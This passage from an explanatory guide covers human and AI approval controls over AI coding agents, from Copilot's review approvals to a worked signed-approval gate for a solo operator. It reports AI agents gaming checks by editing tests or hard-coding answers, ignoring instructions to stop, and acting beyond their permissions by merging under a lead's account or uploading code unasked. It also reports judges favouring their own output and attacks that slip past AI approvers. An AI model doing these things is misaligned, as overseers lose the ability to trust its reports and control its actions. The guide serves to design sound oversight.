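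Leah has no peers, so she can copy only half of that remedy. She can keep the permission to delete live systems out of the agent's account, and preferably out of her everyday work account too.

Later outages at Amazon's shopping business also raised the question of who the maker is, though less obviously. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (March 2026) reported a meeting about a run of incidents and a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted a reference to such changes before the meeting. Amazon told Fortune that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers, which contradicts the Ars Technica headline.

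Amazon also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The agent changed nothing itself, so restricting its account would not have prevented the mistake, but a colleague who asked where the advice came from might have. If Leah acts on bad advice from her agent, the log will show an ordinary change by Leah, and she can trace the cause only if she has kept the conversation.

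## When an AI does the checking

Leah has no colleague to review what her agent writes, but she can ask a second AI to do it. GitHub used to treat such a review as advice. Since 1 September 2026 it has let administrators count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a repository requires, so software can now act as the checker.

### Copilot's approval at the gate

Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, this assessment alone has no effect on the merge. Copilot can also give actual approvals, but these are off by default. Administrators can allow them for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and a repository's administrators can limit them to certain file paths. Priya's company could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to its payment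 rules.

If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. Someone then has to request another review, unless the team has set GitHub to send new pushes to Copilot automatically.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, considers Copilot's new ability to approve pull requests better built than the headlines suggest, but advises teams to talk to someone outside the development team before enabling it. An auditor who reads "one approval required" in a company's settings now has to ask whether that approval must come from a person.

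Teams can store instructions for Copilot's reviews in the repository, and Copilot reads them from the branch under review. This lets developers try new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a maker change the checker's instructions in the same pull request that the checker is about to examine. To guard against this, a team can require a named group to approve changes to the instruction files, using the rule described in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026).

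Anthropic's competing feature, Claude Approvals, is in public beta. It reads its policy from the repository's default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the policy that applies to it. But Claude Code Docs' *Claude Approvals* lists several ways a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. The author can count as one of the required people, so the author alone may satisfy a policy that requires one person. A rule that lets Claude approve also doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has examined unless the team separately requires a passing review.

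An AI can also check another AI's work. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The announcement of approvals a few days later mentions no exception for those pull requests, so a team that wants a person to review them should write that into its own rules.

According to Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, a language model has also been able to answer some of an agent's permission requests since 26 October. The model approves commands, file access and web addresses that it classifies as clearly safe, and a person decides the rest. This should reduce approval fatigue, but a harmful request that the model wrongly classifies as safe never reaches a person.

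### What makes an AI checker independent

Suppose an AI agent writes the change to the payment limit and repeats Priya's original mistake of counting only payments that have already gone out. Whether a second AI catches the mistake depends on what it has in common with the first.

| Difference between checker and maker | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate session | The checker doesn't start from assumptions that built up in the maker's conversation | Every session of the same model has the same training |
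| No access to the maker's reasoning | The maker can't prime the checker with an explanation | Comments and names in the code may suggest the same explanation |
| A different model | The checker may notice what the maker's model tends to overlook | Many models share some weaknesses |
| Different evidence | The checker can find errors that the diff doesn't show | The new evidence may be wrong too |

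A *session* is one conversation with a model, including everything the model has read and written in it. If the agent has already reasoned that pending payments "clear within seconds" and can be ignored, a review in the same session starts with that claim in its context. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) cites research in which one model both produced and graded work in a shared context. The scores it gave rose while the quality of the work stalled or fell.

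The checker should still see the operator's original request. Without it, the checker can judge whether a deletion script runs correctly, but not whether anyone asked for the deletion.

Different evidence can be as simple as another file. In an example from GitHub, an AI reviewer warned that a missing product would crash a program, but a file outside the proposed change showed that the program already handled missing products. A checker that could see only the proposed change couldn't have dismissed the warning. For the payment limit, the best evidence might come from letting the checker submit two payments at once in a test copy of the program.

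### How often models make the same mistakes

If two models tend to be wrong about the same things, using one to check the other adds little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this overlap in rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models.

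When n answers have errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many unrelated answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty answers from different models therefore gave about as much information as 1.65 independent answers. By the same formula, thirty answers from a single model would give as much as 1.1.

Larger models have shown high correlations too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so different questions may explain part of the gap. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately.

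Neither study measured missed bugs. If the correlations carried over to code review and two reviewers each missed 40% of bugs, about 38% of bugs would get past both reviewers if they were the same model and 30% if they were different models, compared with 16% if their misses were unrelated.

Choosing a checker from another company may help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer substantially more often if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. The study of small models, however, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

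*Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models agree with each other more often. A firm that upgrades both its maker and its checker may therefore have fewer errors overall, but both could miss a larger share of those that remain.

Two models can also agree on a wrong answer simply because it is tempting. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks every model each question five times, then compares the number of wrong answers a pair shares with the number expected from the other models' answers.

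GitHub has tested the effect of repeating an AI review of code. According to its explanation, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), if a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a particular bug, three independent runs would find it 94% of the time. As with human checkers, the gain shrinks if the runs tend to miss the same bugs. GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run, and reports that some bugs remain hard for a given model to find however many times it is run.

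GitHub then compared GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, alone and together, at a cost of $3 per pull request. The best single-model arrangement found 61.3% of critical bugs, and the best combination of the two found 66.2%. Mixing models thus caught about one in eight of the critical bugs that the single-model arrangement missed, a useful gain at no extra cost. The combination still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

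An earlier GitHub feature, Rubber Duck, has one company's model criticise the work of an agent that runs on another company's model. It reviews the work after the agent drafts a plan, after it makes complicated changes, and before it runs the tests it has written. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reports that adding a GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus on a coding benchmark. GitHub compared the pair with Sonnet alone, so some of the gain may come from having any reviewer at all.

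### Models judging their own work

An AI checker may also notice a flaw but judge it too leniently. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. It also cites research on other biases, including favouring an answer for its length or position.

Self-preference varies widely, and some models score their own answers lower than other models do. In *UDA* (2025), the scores models gave their own answers on one public benchmark ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than the scores other models gave the same answers. On a second set of questions, the range was from 21% lower to 56% higher.

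Hiding the author's name may not stop a model from favouring its own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own writing to some extent. The better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own work. The preference grew stronger when models repeatedly revised their own output. *UDA* cites a finding that showing real names reduced self-preference in large models but increased it in smaller ones.

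Most of this research concerns judges that score or compare answers to general questions. A code reviewer usually looks for faults in a single change, so the effect could be much larger or smaller. A team could measure it by planting equivalent flaws in code from its usual model and from another model, then comparing how often the checker catches them in each.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Published tests of AI reviewers usually report *recall*, which is the same as a detection rate, and *precision*, the share of a reviewer's comments that point to real problems. In November 2026, GitHub published both for three versions of Copilot's review:

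| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | Four, all one model | Three, all one model | Eight, across three models |
| How Copilot combines their findings | Voting | Another AI checks them | Another AI checks them |
| Estimated detection rate | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Comments per review | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | About 12 minutes |
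| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

The tests of Lite and Balanced covered 1.4 million pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, so Max's higher detection rate may partly reflect different code.

The detection rates are probably too high. GitHub estimates them by comparing Copilot's comments with problems that other agents or people found, which leaves out any problem that everyone missed. If AI reviewers share blind spots, the estimates will be most inflated for the kinds of problems where those blind spots are largest.

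Precision matters because every false alarm takes time to dismiss. At 75% precision, one comment in four is a false alarm. Precision can be much lower in security research. Help Net Security describes a study of networking software in which researchers examined 312 possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 99. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and validating its results took about 80 more.

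Voting reduces false alarms but can also discard real bugs. In GitHub's example, three reviewers check a short program that keeps temporary copies of product details. All three report that the copies expire too soon. Two report that renaming a product leaves the old name in its copy, and one raises the false alarm about missing products. If a finding needs two votes, Copilot reports both real bugs and drops the false alarm. If it needs three, Copilot also drops the renaming bug.

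This can be a sensible tradeoff for comments, but it is riskier for approvals, because the main reason to have a second reviewer is to catch problems the first one misses. A team that builds its own AI gate should let one serious finding block a change until somebody has looked into it.

Benchmark results vary widely. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests. Given only the diff, the models detected 15% to 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. Newer models have since replaced them.

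GitHub's figures of 61.3% and 66.2% come from its own benchmark, ReviewBench, which has 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) explains that GitHub collected possible issues from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, then kept those that passed a common assessment. Kumar counted only issues that people had flagged, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much AI reviewers improved between March and November.

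The software around a model can affect the quality of its checks as much as the model does, so a company that asks only which model does the checking may learn little about how well it checks. *OpenCodeReview* describes a system that surrounds an AI reviewer with fixed, rule-based steps. In a test on 200 pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments, the system scored 25.10% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 11.57% for Claude Code using the same model.

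These figures don't measure how often Copilot approves a flawed change. If 10% of changes had a serious flaw and Copilot approved whenever it found none, a 61% detection rate would mean that 3.9% of all changes were approved with a serious flaw. The real figure could be lower if Copilot also withholds approval when it is unsure.

### Judgment and deterministic checks

Unlike a *deterministic check*, which always gives the same result for the same input, an AI reviewer can give different results from one run to the next. This is why GitHub benefits from running one model several times.

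| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | The program gives the expected result in the cases someone wrote down | Cases nobody thought of, such as two payments submitted at once |
| Type check | Every value is of the kind the code expects, such as a number or a date | A value of the right kind with the wrong meaning |
| Balance reconciliation | Two records agree | An error that is in both records |
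| AI review | A model found no problem in what it read | Almost anything, and the misses can change from run to run |

GitHub's example shows why a team may need both kinds. The programmer meant 60 seconds but passed 60 to a function that expects milliseconds, so the copies expire a thousand times too soon. An ordinary type check accepts 60 because it is a number, and a test catches the mistake only if it checks the expiry time. All three AI reviewers caught it by comparing the two names in the code, one ending in "seconds" and the other in "ms".

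Citibank's Revlon payment needed a simple comparison of totals. An AI reviewer might have noticed that the totals didn't match, or it might have accepted the emails that said the principal would stay in the bank.

Deterministic checks also miss different errors than AI reviewers do. A test can miss whatever its author didn't anticipate, however capable the model that wrote the code, so adding a test may catch more than adding a third AI reviewer. This holds only if the maker can't weaken the test. Macedo cites cases in which agents edited a test instead of fixing the code, or wrote the expected answer into the program. He recommends confirming that a new test fails on the faulty code before trusting a pass on the repaired version.

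Macedo ranks these checks on a five-level "verification ladder". He applied it to 50 published *loops*, which are sets of instructions that let a coding agent work, check its results and continue until it reaches a goal.

| Level | Kind of verification | Loops that mainly use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic, such as a test of an exact result | 25 |
| 2 | A fixed rule, such as a required format | 10 |
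| 3 | Results from real use, such as a deployment or a customer's response | 3 |
| 4 | Another model's judgment | 11 |
| 5 | A person's approval | 1 |

The counts describe one public catalogue that Macedo classified by himself. He did not test which loops produced better work. His main advice is not to treat level 4 like level 1. If a team has to rely on a model's opinion, he wants it to come from a different model than the maker.

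He places human approval last and calls it "supervision, not a check". This order suits his purpose of working out how far an agent can run unattended, because a loop that has to wait for Leah's approval at three in the morning isn't unattended. The order makes less sense as a ranking of how well each method catches errors. People's detection rates can be measured, and the nurses who checked alone in the 2026 trial found about two-thirds of the planted errors.

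Macedo also recommends human approval before any irreversible action, and 36% of the loops include it somewhere, mostly before destructive, financial or external actions. It would be strange to rely on approval there if it were only supervision. A person can phone the supplier or decide that the request itself was a mistake, and no test does either. Macedo's description of approval as supervision fits better when a person presses "approve" without reading.

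### Can an AI's approval replace a person's?

GitHub argues that human reviewers can't read every line of the growing amount of code that agents write. Its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot already does more than one in five code reviews on the platform. Copilot can review a change in four minutes at any hour, and it reviews the four hundredth change of the day with the same effort as the first. That is an advantage over a tired person, although the same effort doesn't guarantee the same findings.

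The usual objection to AI checkers is that they can't be held accountable. Before the September change, Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* told developers to rely on people for architectural decisions, difficult trade-offs and final sign-off. A colleague who approves a bad change can explain the decision afterwards and may be more careful because of it, whereas Copilot has no job or reputation to lose.

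A company can partly answer this by holding someone responsible for the rule. An administrator who lets Copilot approve changes to the help pages has in effect given a standing authorisation, so the company can hold the administrator responsible for choosing those files and measuring the results. But only the maker has taken responsibility for the individual change.

Shared blind spots are harder to address. A weakness in a widely used model affects every company that relies on it, while any weakness Owen has as a reviewer affects one team. An attacker can also practise against the model by submitting versions of a harmful change to a private repository until Copilot finds nothing wrong. To practise against Owen, the attacker would have to show him the failed attempts.

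An AI checker also protects less well than a colleague against some of the dangers maker-checker control addresses. It can catch honest mistakes, and nobody can bribe it with a share of the proceeds. But a thief who steals Priya's login can also request Copilot's review, so one stolen account may be enough to get a well-disguised change approved.

A company that lets Copilot give one of the two approvals can't truthfully claim to meet SLSA Level 4, even if Copilot finds more bugs than the human reviewer it replaced.

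Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that identify people from biometric data, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate.

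This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027. The AI is in effect the maker of the identification, and the law requires two human checkers. If both checkers see the system's suggested match first, it primes them with the same answer, so they need other evidence of who the person is.

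## A worked design for one operator and an AI agent

Leah can combine several of these safeguards into one procedure where the agent prepares each change and she approves the important ones. Each part of the design below resembles part of a documented system, but nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole design. The amounts, limits and times in the examples are invented.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) is the nearest thing to a trial, and it covers nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects. Abdo and Brom approved a written document at each stage before Claude Code started the next. A separate AI reviewer checked each document against a fixed list of defects. After each batch of tasks, an AI "orchestrator" compared the project's files with an earlier inventory to find changes that no task had declared.

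Almost all of these controls were instructions to the model they were meant to control. The orchestrator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 comparisons. Its instructions required it to stop work each time, but it stopped only four times. This is a good reason to have ordinary software stop the work instead. It is not evidence of a runaway agent, because in most of the 11 cases the changes came from the authors' own requests or from other software on the computer.

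### The procedure

Leah first writes a short statement of the effect she wants and its limits, and signs it with a key on her phone. For a code change, the limits might include the files the agent may edit, the results that must stay the same and the date the statement expires. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot experiment in which Claude Code never acted outside the request when the prompt listed what was and wasn't authorised. Without that list, it acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs. Leah's signature also lets the gate detect whether anyone has edited the limits since she signed them.

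The agent works under its own account, which can save proposals but can't merge code, post to the ledger, use Leah's signing key or change the gate's settings. Leah keeps the gate's administrator login off the computer where the agent runs. She also removes direct access to the live code and ledger from her everyday account, so the agent can't bypass the gate by using that account.

Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology company where this separation was missing. Of 263 merges that required a review by someone other than the author, the only approval for 71 came from an agent using the technical lead's account. A developer reports in Tech Trenches that an agent uploaded code twice in one session without asking. The developer then wrote a rule against it, but the agent could still overlook the rule.

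When the agent submits its work, the gate copies the result to storage the agent can't write to and computes a digest of the copy. This frozen package contains the change, the live content it would replace and the digest of Leah's statement. Every later step uses the package, so the agent can't alter the change after someone has examined it.

The gate next runs deterministic checks on a clean machine. It takes the required tests from the live version, so the agent can't weaken them. It also compares the list of changed files with the list in Leah's statement. This comparison should cover everywhere the agent can write. The comparison Abdo and Brom studied covered a single folder and missed any change outside it.

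A second AI, preferably from a different developer, then compares the package with the statement. It works in a new session, can't edit anything and doesn't see the first agent's explanation. The evidence that a new session helps is mixed. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which a reviewer in a new session found more planted errors than a second review in the same session, but did not do significantly better than a single same-session review. In Leah's design, the second AI can hold back a change but can't approve one.

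Ordinary software then generates a page from the frozen package, showing Leah what the change will do. If she agrees with the change, her phone signs the digest together with her decision. The page must come from the gate because the phone's usual signing method doesn't display what it signs.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes and tests a similar approval step. In one example, an agent emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies it to an attacker. Fifteen language models acted as the approver. All 15 approved the email when given the agent's own description and refused it when given a description generated from the actual email. Across a wider set of attacks, the generated description raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw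 in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't measure how often Leah would notice an attack.

In the same experiments, approval on a phone had no measurable advantage over approval on a trustworthy screen on the agent's computer. Leah still has reason to use her phone, because an agent or thief that took over her computer could change what its screen shows.

Finally, the gate verifies the signature, confirms that the live content still matches the version the agent started from, and applies the stored copy. It sends a log entry to storage controlled by Leah's accountant, where the gate can add entries but neither Leah nor the agent can edit or delete them.

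### Three risk tiers

If Leah reviewed every change in this way, approval fatigue would soon make her reviews worthless. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Leah can use the same two questions to set three tiers:

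| | Harm under £200 | Harm of £200 to £2,000 | Harm over £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo completely | Low | Middle | High |
| Takes effort to undo, or only partly possible | Middle | Middle | High |
| Impossible to undo | Middle | High | High |

"Harm" here means the worst loss that Leah or anyone else could plausibly suffer before she notices and repairs it. The length of a change is a poor guide to its harm, since one line of code can alter every invoice.

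For low-tier changes, Leah signs a standing statement, such as "correct spelling on the help pages", and renews it each month. The gate applies changes that fall within the statement and pass both the deterministic checks and the AI review, and Leah later inspects a random sample of them. The gate limits how many low-tier changes the agent can make in a day, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

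Middle-tier changes go through the full procedure. High-tier changes also need either a 48-hour wait or the approval of an outside human. During the wait, the gate sends notices to Leah's phone, and she can cancel the change. The outsider can be her accountant for changes involving money or another developer for code. Outside approval lets an urgent security repair go ahead at once when waiting two days might do more harm than the repair.

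In pseudocode, the gate's last step looks like this:

```
apply(package):
    require statement has operator's valid signature and has not expired
    require package is within statement.limits
    require live content = package.old_content
    require every deterministic check passed
    require AI review is complete with no open serious finding
    if tier is MIDDLE or HIGH:
        require operator's valid signature on digest(package)
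    if tier is HIGH:
        require 48 hours since that signature
             or outsider's valid signature on digest(package)
    send log entry to the outside copy
    make the change
```

Fixed rules in the gate assign the tier, so the agent can't get a dangerous change into a lower tier by describing it as small. Leah can move a change up a tier but not down. The high tier includes anything the rules don't cover, any change to the gate's settings, the list of keys or the agent's permissions, and any removal of a required test.

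The rules also need to account for who a change affects. Shi and DiFranzo point out that access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent the authority to cancel another person's meeting. Leah's agent can read thousands of salon appointments, but only the salon or its client should decide to cancel one.

Some work deserves attention even if Leah could undo it easily. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an engineer who supervised four AI agents more closely on business rules and user-facing features than on simpler parts. Leah could likewise put every change to prices or invoices in the middle tier or above.

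### A change to an invoice calculation

Leah's program prepares invoices for salons. A client with a £5 voucher who books two treatments currently gets £5 off each, so the salon loses £5. In her statement, Leah tells the agent to deduct the voucher once per invoice, leave invoices without vouchers unchanged, and edit only the invoice calculation and its tests.

The program produces about 40 invoices a day. If a bad change made each of them wrong by £10 and nobody noticed for two days, the harm would be £800. Leah could restore the old code at once, but the salons would have to correct the invoices they had already sent. This puts the change in the middle tier.

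The agent's first version deducts the voucher from the first treatment only, and it passes all the tests. The gate then recalculates last month's 1,240 invoices with the old and new code. Only 31 change, all of them invoices with a voucher and two treatments, and each rises by £5. This looks like the result Leah wanted.

The AI checker, however, reports that a voucher worth more than the first treatment would lose part of its value. Leah tries this in a test copy with a £3 fringe trim and a £40 haircut. The client should pay £38, but the new code charges £40. The old code charged £35, so this invoice rose by £5 like the others and did not stand out in the summary.

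Leah signs a rejection and adds a test for cheap first treatments. The agent submits a second version, which has a new digest and goes through every check again. This time, 29 of last month's invoices rise by £5 and two rise by £3. Leah works out those two by hand, finds them correct and approves the change.

### A correction to a ledger entry

In March, Leah's hosting company took £540 from her bank account, but she entered £450 in her ledger. The ledger therefore shows a bank balance of £6,310, which is £90 more than the bank's figure of £6,220. She asks the agent to correct the cost to £540 by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. She has already used the March figures in a tax return, so a wrong correction would take some effort to undo. This change also belongs in the middle tier.

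The agent prepares an entry that adds £90 to hosting costs and takes £90 off the bank balance. The gate checks that the two sides match and that the new balance agrees with a statement it gets directly from the bank. If the agent had swapped the two sides, they would still match, but the balance would be £6,400, which is £180 too high. The gate would reject the entry before Leah saw it. The AI checker compares the entry with the hosting company's invoice, which could show whether the bank payment itself was wrong.

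The approval records for the first invoice change and the ledger correction contain these fields, with shortened digests:

| Field | Invoice change, first version | Ledger correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0417 | 0421 |
| Digest of statement | 5d1c… | a902… |
| Maker | Agent's account, on Leah's instructions | Agent's account, on Leah's instructions |
| Digest of frozen package | 7be4… | c03f… |
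| Live content it would change | Invoice code, version 88 | Ledger, up to entry 2,316 |
| Tier | Middle | Middle |
| Deterministic checks | 212 tests passed; 31 of 1,240 past invoices change | Both sides match; balance agrees with the bank |
| AI checker | Serious finding: a voucher can lose value | No finding |
| Effect displayed | 31 invoices rise by £5 | Hosting cost rises from £450 to £540 |
| Decision | Rejected by Leah, who requested the change | Approved by Leah, who requested the change |
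| Time signed | 4 May, 10:12 | 4 May, 15:40 |
| Approval expires | Does not apply | 6 May, 15:40 |
| Gate's action | None | Applied 4 May, 15:41 |

The decision field records that Leah requested the change. Without that record, an auditor might mistake her signature for an independent check.

### Published systems with similar parts

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for controlling coding agents, also ties a separate review to exact content. One AI writes the code, and another reviews it but can't edit it. The reviewer's report has to match the digest of the code under review. Only a separate program, the State Gateway, can record that the work has moved to its next stage.

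Zhao and colleagues compared LoopSkill with two simpler arrangements on 20 real programming problems, with 30 minutes for each attempt. Hidden tests determined whether the code was correct:

| Arrangement | Correct results |
|---|---|
| One ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| Coding agent and separate reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

None of LoopSkill's 19 scored attempts completed its own approval process, even when the code was correct. In eight cases, the process failed because a report or digest didn't have the required form. The AI had to copy identifiers and choose between several digests, and small mistakes blocked good work. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should fill in these details, so Leah's gate computes the digest itself.

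The comparison is weak evidence about approval systems in general. Zhao and colleagues planned a larger experiment but cut it short after seeing some of the results. The 30-minute limit also penalised any extra step. They did not measure how often LoopSkill would accept a change it should have rejected, so the experiment shows the drawbacks of strict control more fully than its benefits.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) tested whether it helps to require that an approval match the exact action. AI agents set power limits on a simulated electricity grid. In one arrangement they could choose whether to use a checking program, and in the other the grid accepted only the exact limits the program had verified. Requiring the check changed little, because the agents usually used it anyway. Nearly all the safety violations came from limits that the program had wrongly verified, mostly when labels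 in the grid's data were wrong. When the program tested the grid with a small probe, 44 of the 135 sets of limits it verified were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 when it used a larger probe. Leah would therefore probably gain more from improving the evidence behind her checks, such as the direct bank statement, than from making the signatures more elaborate.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which documents an AI agent may rely on. In its "governed" mode, authors can't publish their own versions, even if they have the right to approve other people's. The system enforces this rule at the point where it changes a document's status, so a modified app can't bypass it. But the rule is off by default, and Sulpovar and colleagues recommend leaving it off for collections with a single author. Leah could turn it on and approve documents her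 agent writes. That would satisfy the rule, but an error in her instructions could still get through.

The ContextNest experiments tested whether an AI answers better when it sees only approved, current documents. They did not test the separation rule. On 30 questions where an old version of a document contradicted the current one, the AI passed 97% of the time with ContextNest's selection, 93% with a search that included old versions, and 90% with a search that excluded them. These differences amount to one or two questions. The method could still help with outdated instructions, like the wiki page that misled an Amazon engineer.

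Payment companies are working on a similar division between limits and exact approvals. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed authorisations called *mandates*. An *open* mandate sets limits such as a budget, and a *closed* mandate authorises one exact purchase. Leah's standing statements for low-tier changes resemble open mandates, and her signature on a digest resembles a closed one.

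Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves the exact purchase on a screen that no language model may control. A user who plans to be away signs an open mandate that names the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The merchant must use deterministic software to check that the purchase matches the digest and stays within the limits. The merchant and its payment processor each return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

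Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body developing shared standards for payments by AI agents (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found no complete public deployment to test. It warns that a validly signed purchase may not be what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent relied on.

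### The monthly workload

Suppose Leah's agent submits 200 changes a month: 140 low-tier, 50 middle-tier and 10 high-tier. The times below are assumptions that she should replace with her own measurements.

| Task | Number | Assumed minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a sample of low-tier changes | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| Write statements and review middle-tier changes | 50 | 12 | 600 |
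| Write statements and review high-tier changes, including a second look | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Investigate serious findings from the AI checker | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Handle planted errors | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Renew standing statements and maintain the gate | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | | | **1,430** |

This comes to nearly 24 hours a month, or about 72 minutes on each of 20 working days. If Leah gave every low-tier change the 12 minutes she gives a middle-tier one, the total would rise to almost 51 hours.

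The estimate depends heavily on how she sets the tiers. Moving ten more changes a month from the low tier to the middle one adds about two hours. An outsider who spent 30 minutes on each high-tier change would add five hours, which she would probably pay for at a professional's hourly rate.

Bad work from the agent could also raise the total. The developer in Tech Trenches made 32 corrections after implementation across 17 pull requests, even though AI reviewers had already examined the plans. Some of these took human judgment. For example, both AI reviewers defended code that hid the "copy" button from logged-out users, and the developer had to point out that copying text was harmless.

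The gate should limit how many requests can wait for Leah at once. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent that flooded a simulated human approver with requests still got an attack approved 45% to 60% of the time. If ten changes are already waiting, the gate can refuse new submissions until she has dealt with some of them.

### Measuring whether the checks work

Leah can test the gate by submitting an expired approval, a package altered after she signed it, and a package signed with the agent's key instead of hers. The gate should refuse all three. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends two automated tests for an approval step: one checks that the system stops before anything takes effect, and the other checks that it responds correctly to both an approval and a rejection. Leah should run all these tests whenever she changes the gate's software.

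Measuring how well Leah and the AI checker find mistakes requires planted errors. Leah would recognise errors she planted herself, so a separate program can take real changes and swap two digits, remove a limit or edit a file that Leah didn't list. The gate keeps a private list of the planted packages' digests, so it can refuse to apply those packages even if Leah approves them.

Suppose Leah tests the process with 40 planted errors over four months. The deterministic checks catch 16, the AI checker catches 12 of the remaining 24, and Leah catches 6 of the last 12. Together they catch 34 of 40, or 85%. With so few errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%.

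Leah's rate of 50% can't be fairly compared with the total, because she saw only the errors that had already passed two other checks. To measure her on an ordinary mix of errors, the program has to send some planted errors straight to her. She should also count the good changes that the checks reject, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, because a gate that rejected every change would have a perfect detection rate.

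Sampling covers the low-tier changes that nobody reviewed beforehand. The gate chooses the sample at random after the changes have taken effect, so the agent can't predict which ones Leah will inspect. If she finds no errors in n changes, she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is about 19% for the 14 changes she samples in one month, so as many as 27 of the 140 low-tier changes could still be wrong. After a year with no errors in 168 samples, the limit falls to about 1.8%. This assumes that Leah recognises every error she inspects and that the agent's work stays much the same all year. If she switches to a new model, she should start counting again.

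### A dishonest operator

The design does not guard against dishonesty by Leah unless an outsider holds one of the approvals. Otherwise, if the AI checker flagged a backdoor she had asked for, she could dismiss the finding, wait 48 hours and let the gate apply the change.

The outside log would preserve evidence of that, but not of changes she made directly with the administrator login. The accountant could find those only by comparing the live system with the last approved version.

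An outsider's approval prevents such fraud only if Leah can't replace the outsider's key, lower a change's tier or reach the live system by another route. For code, she would have to give up sole control of the account that publishes her program. A salon owner who wants protection from Leah herself should ask whether she has given up that control.
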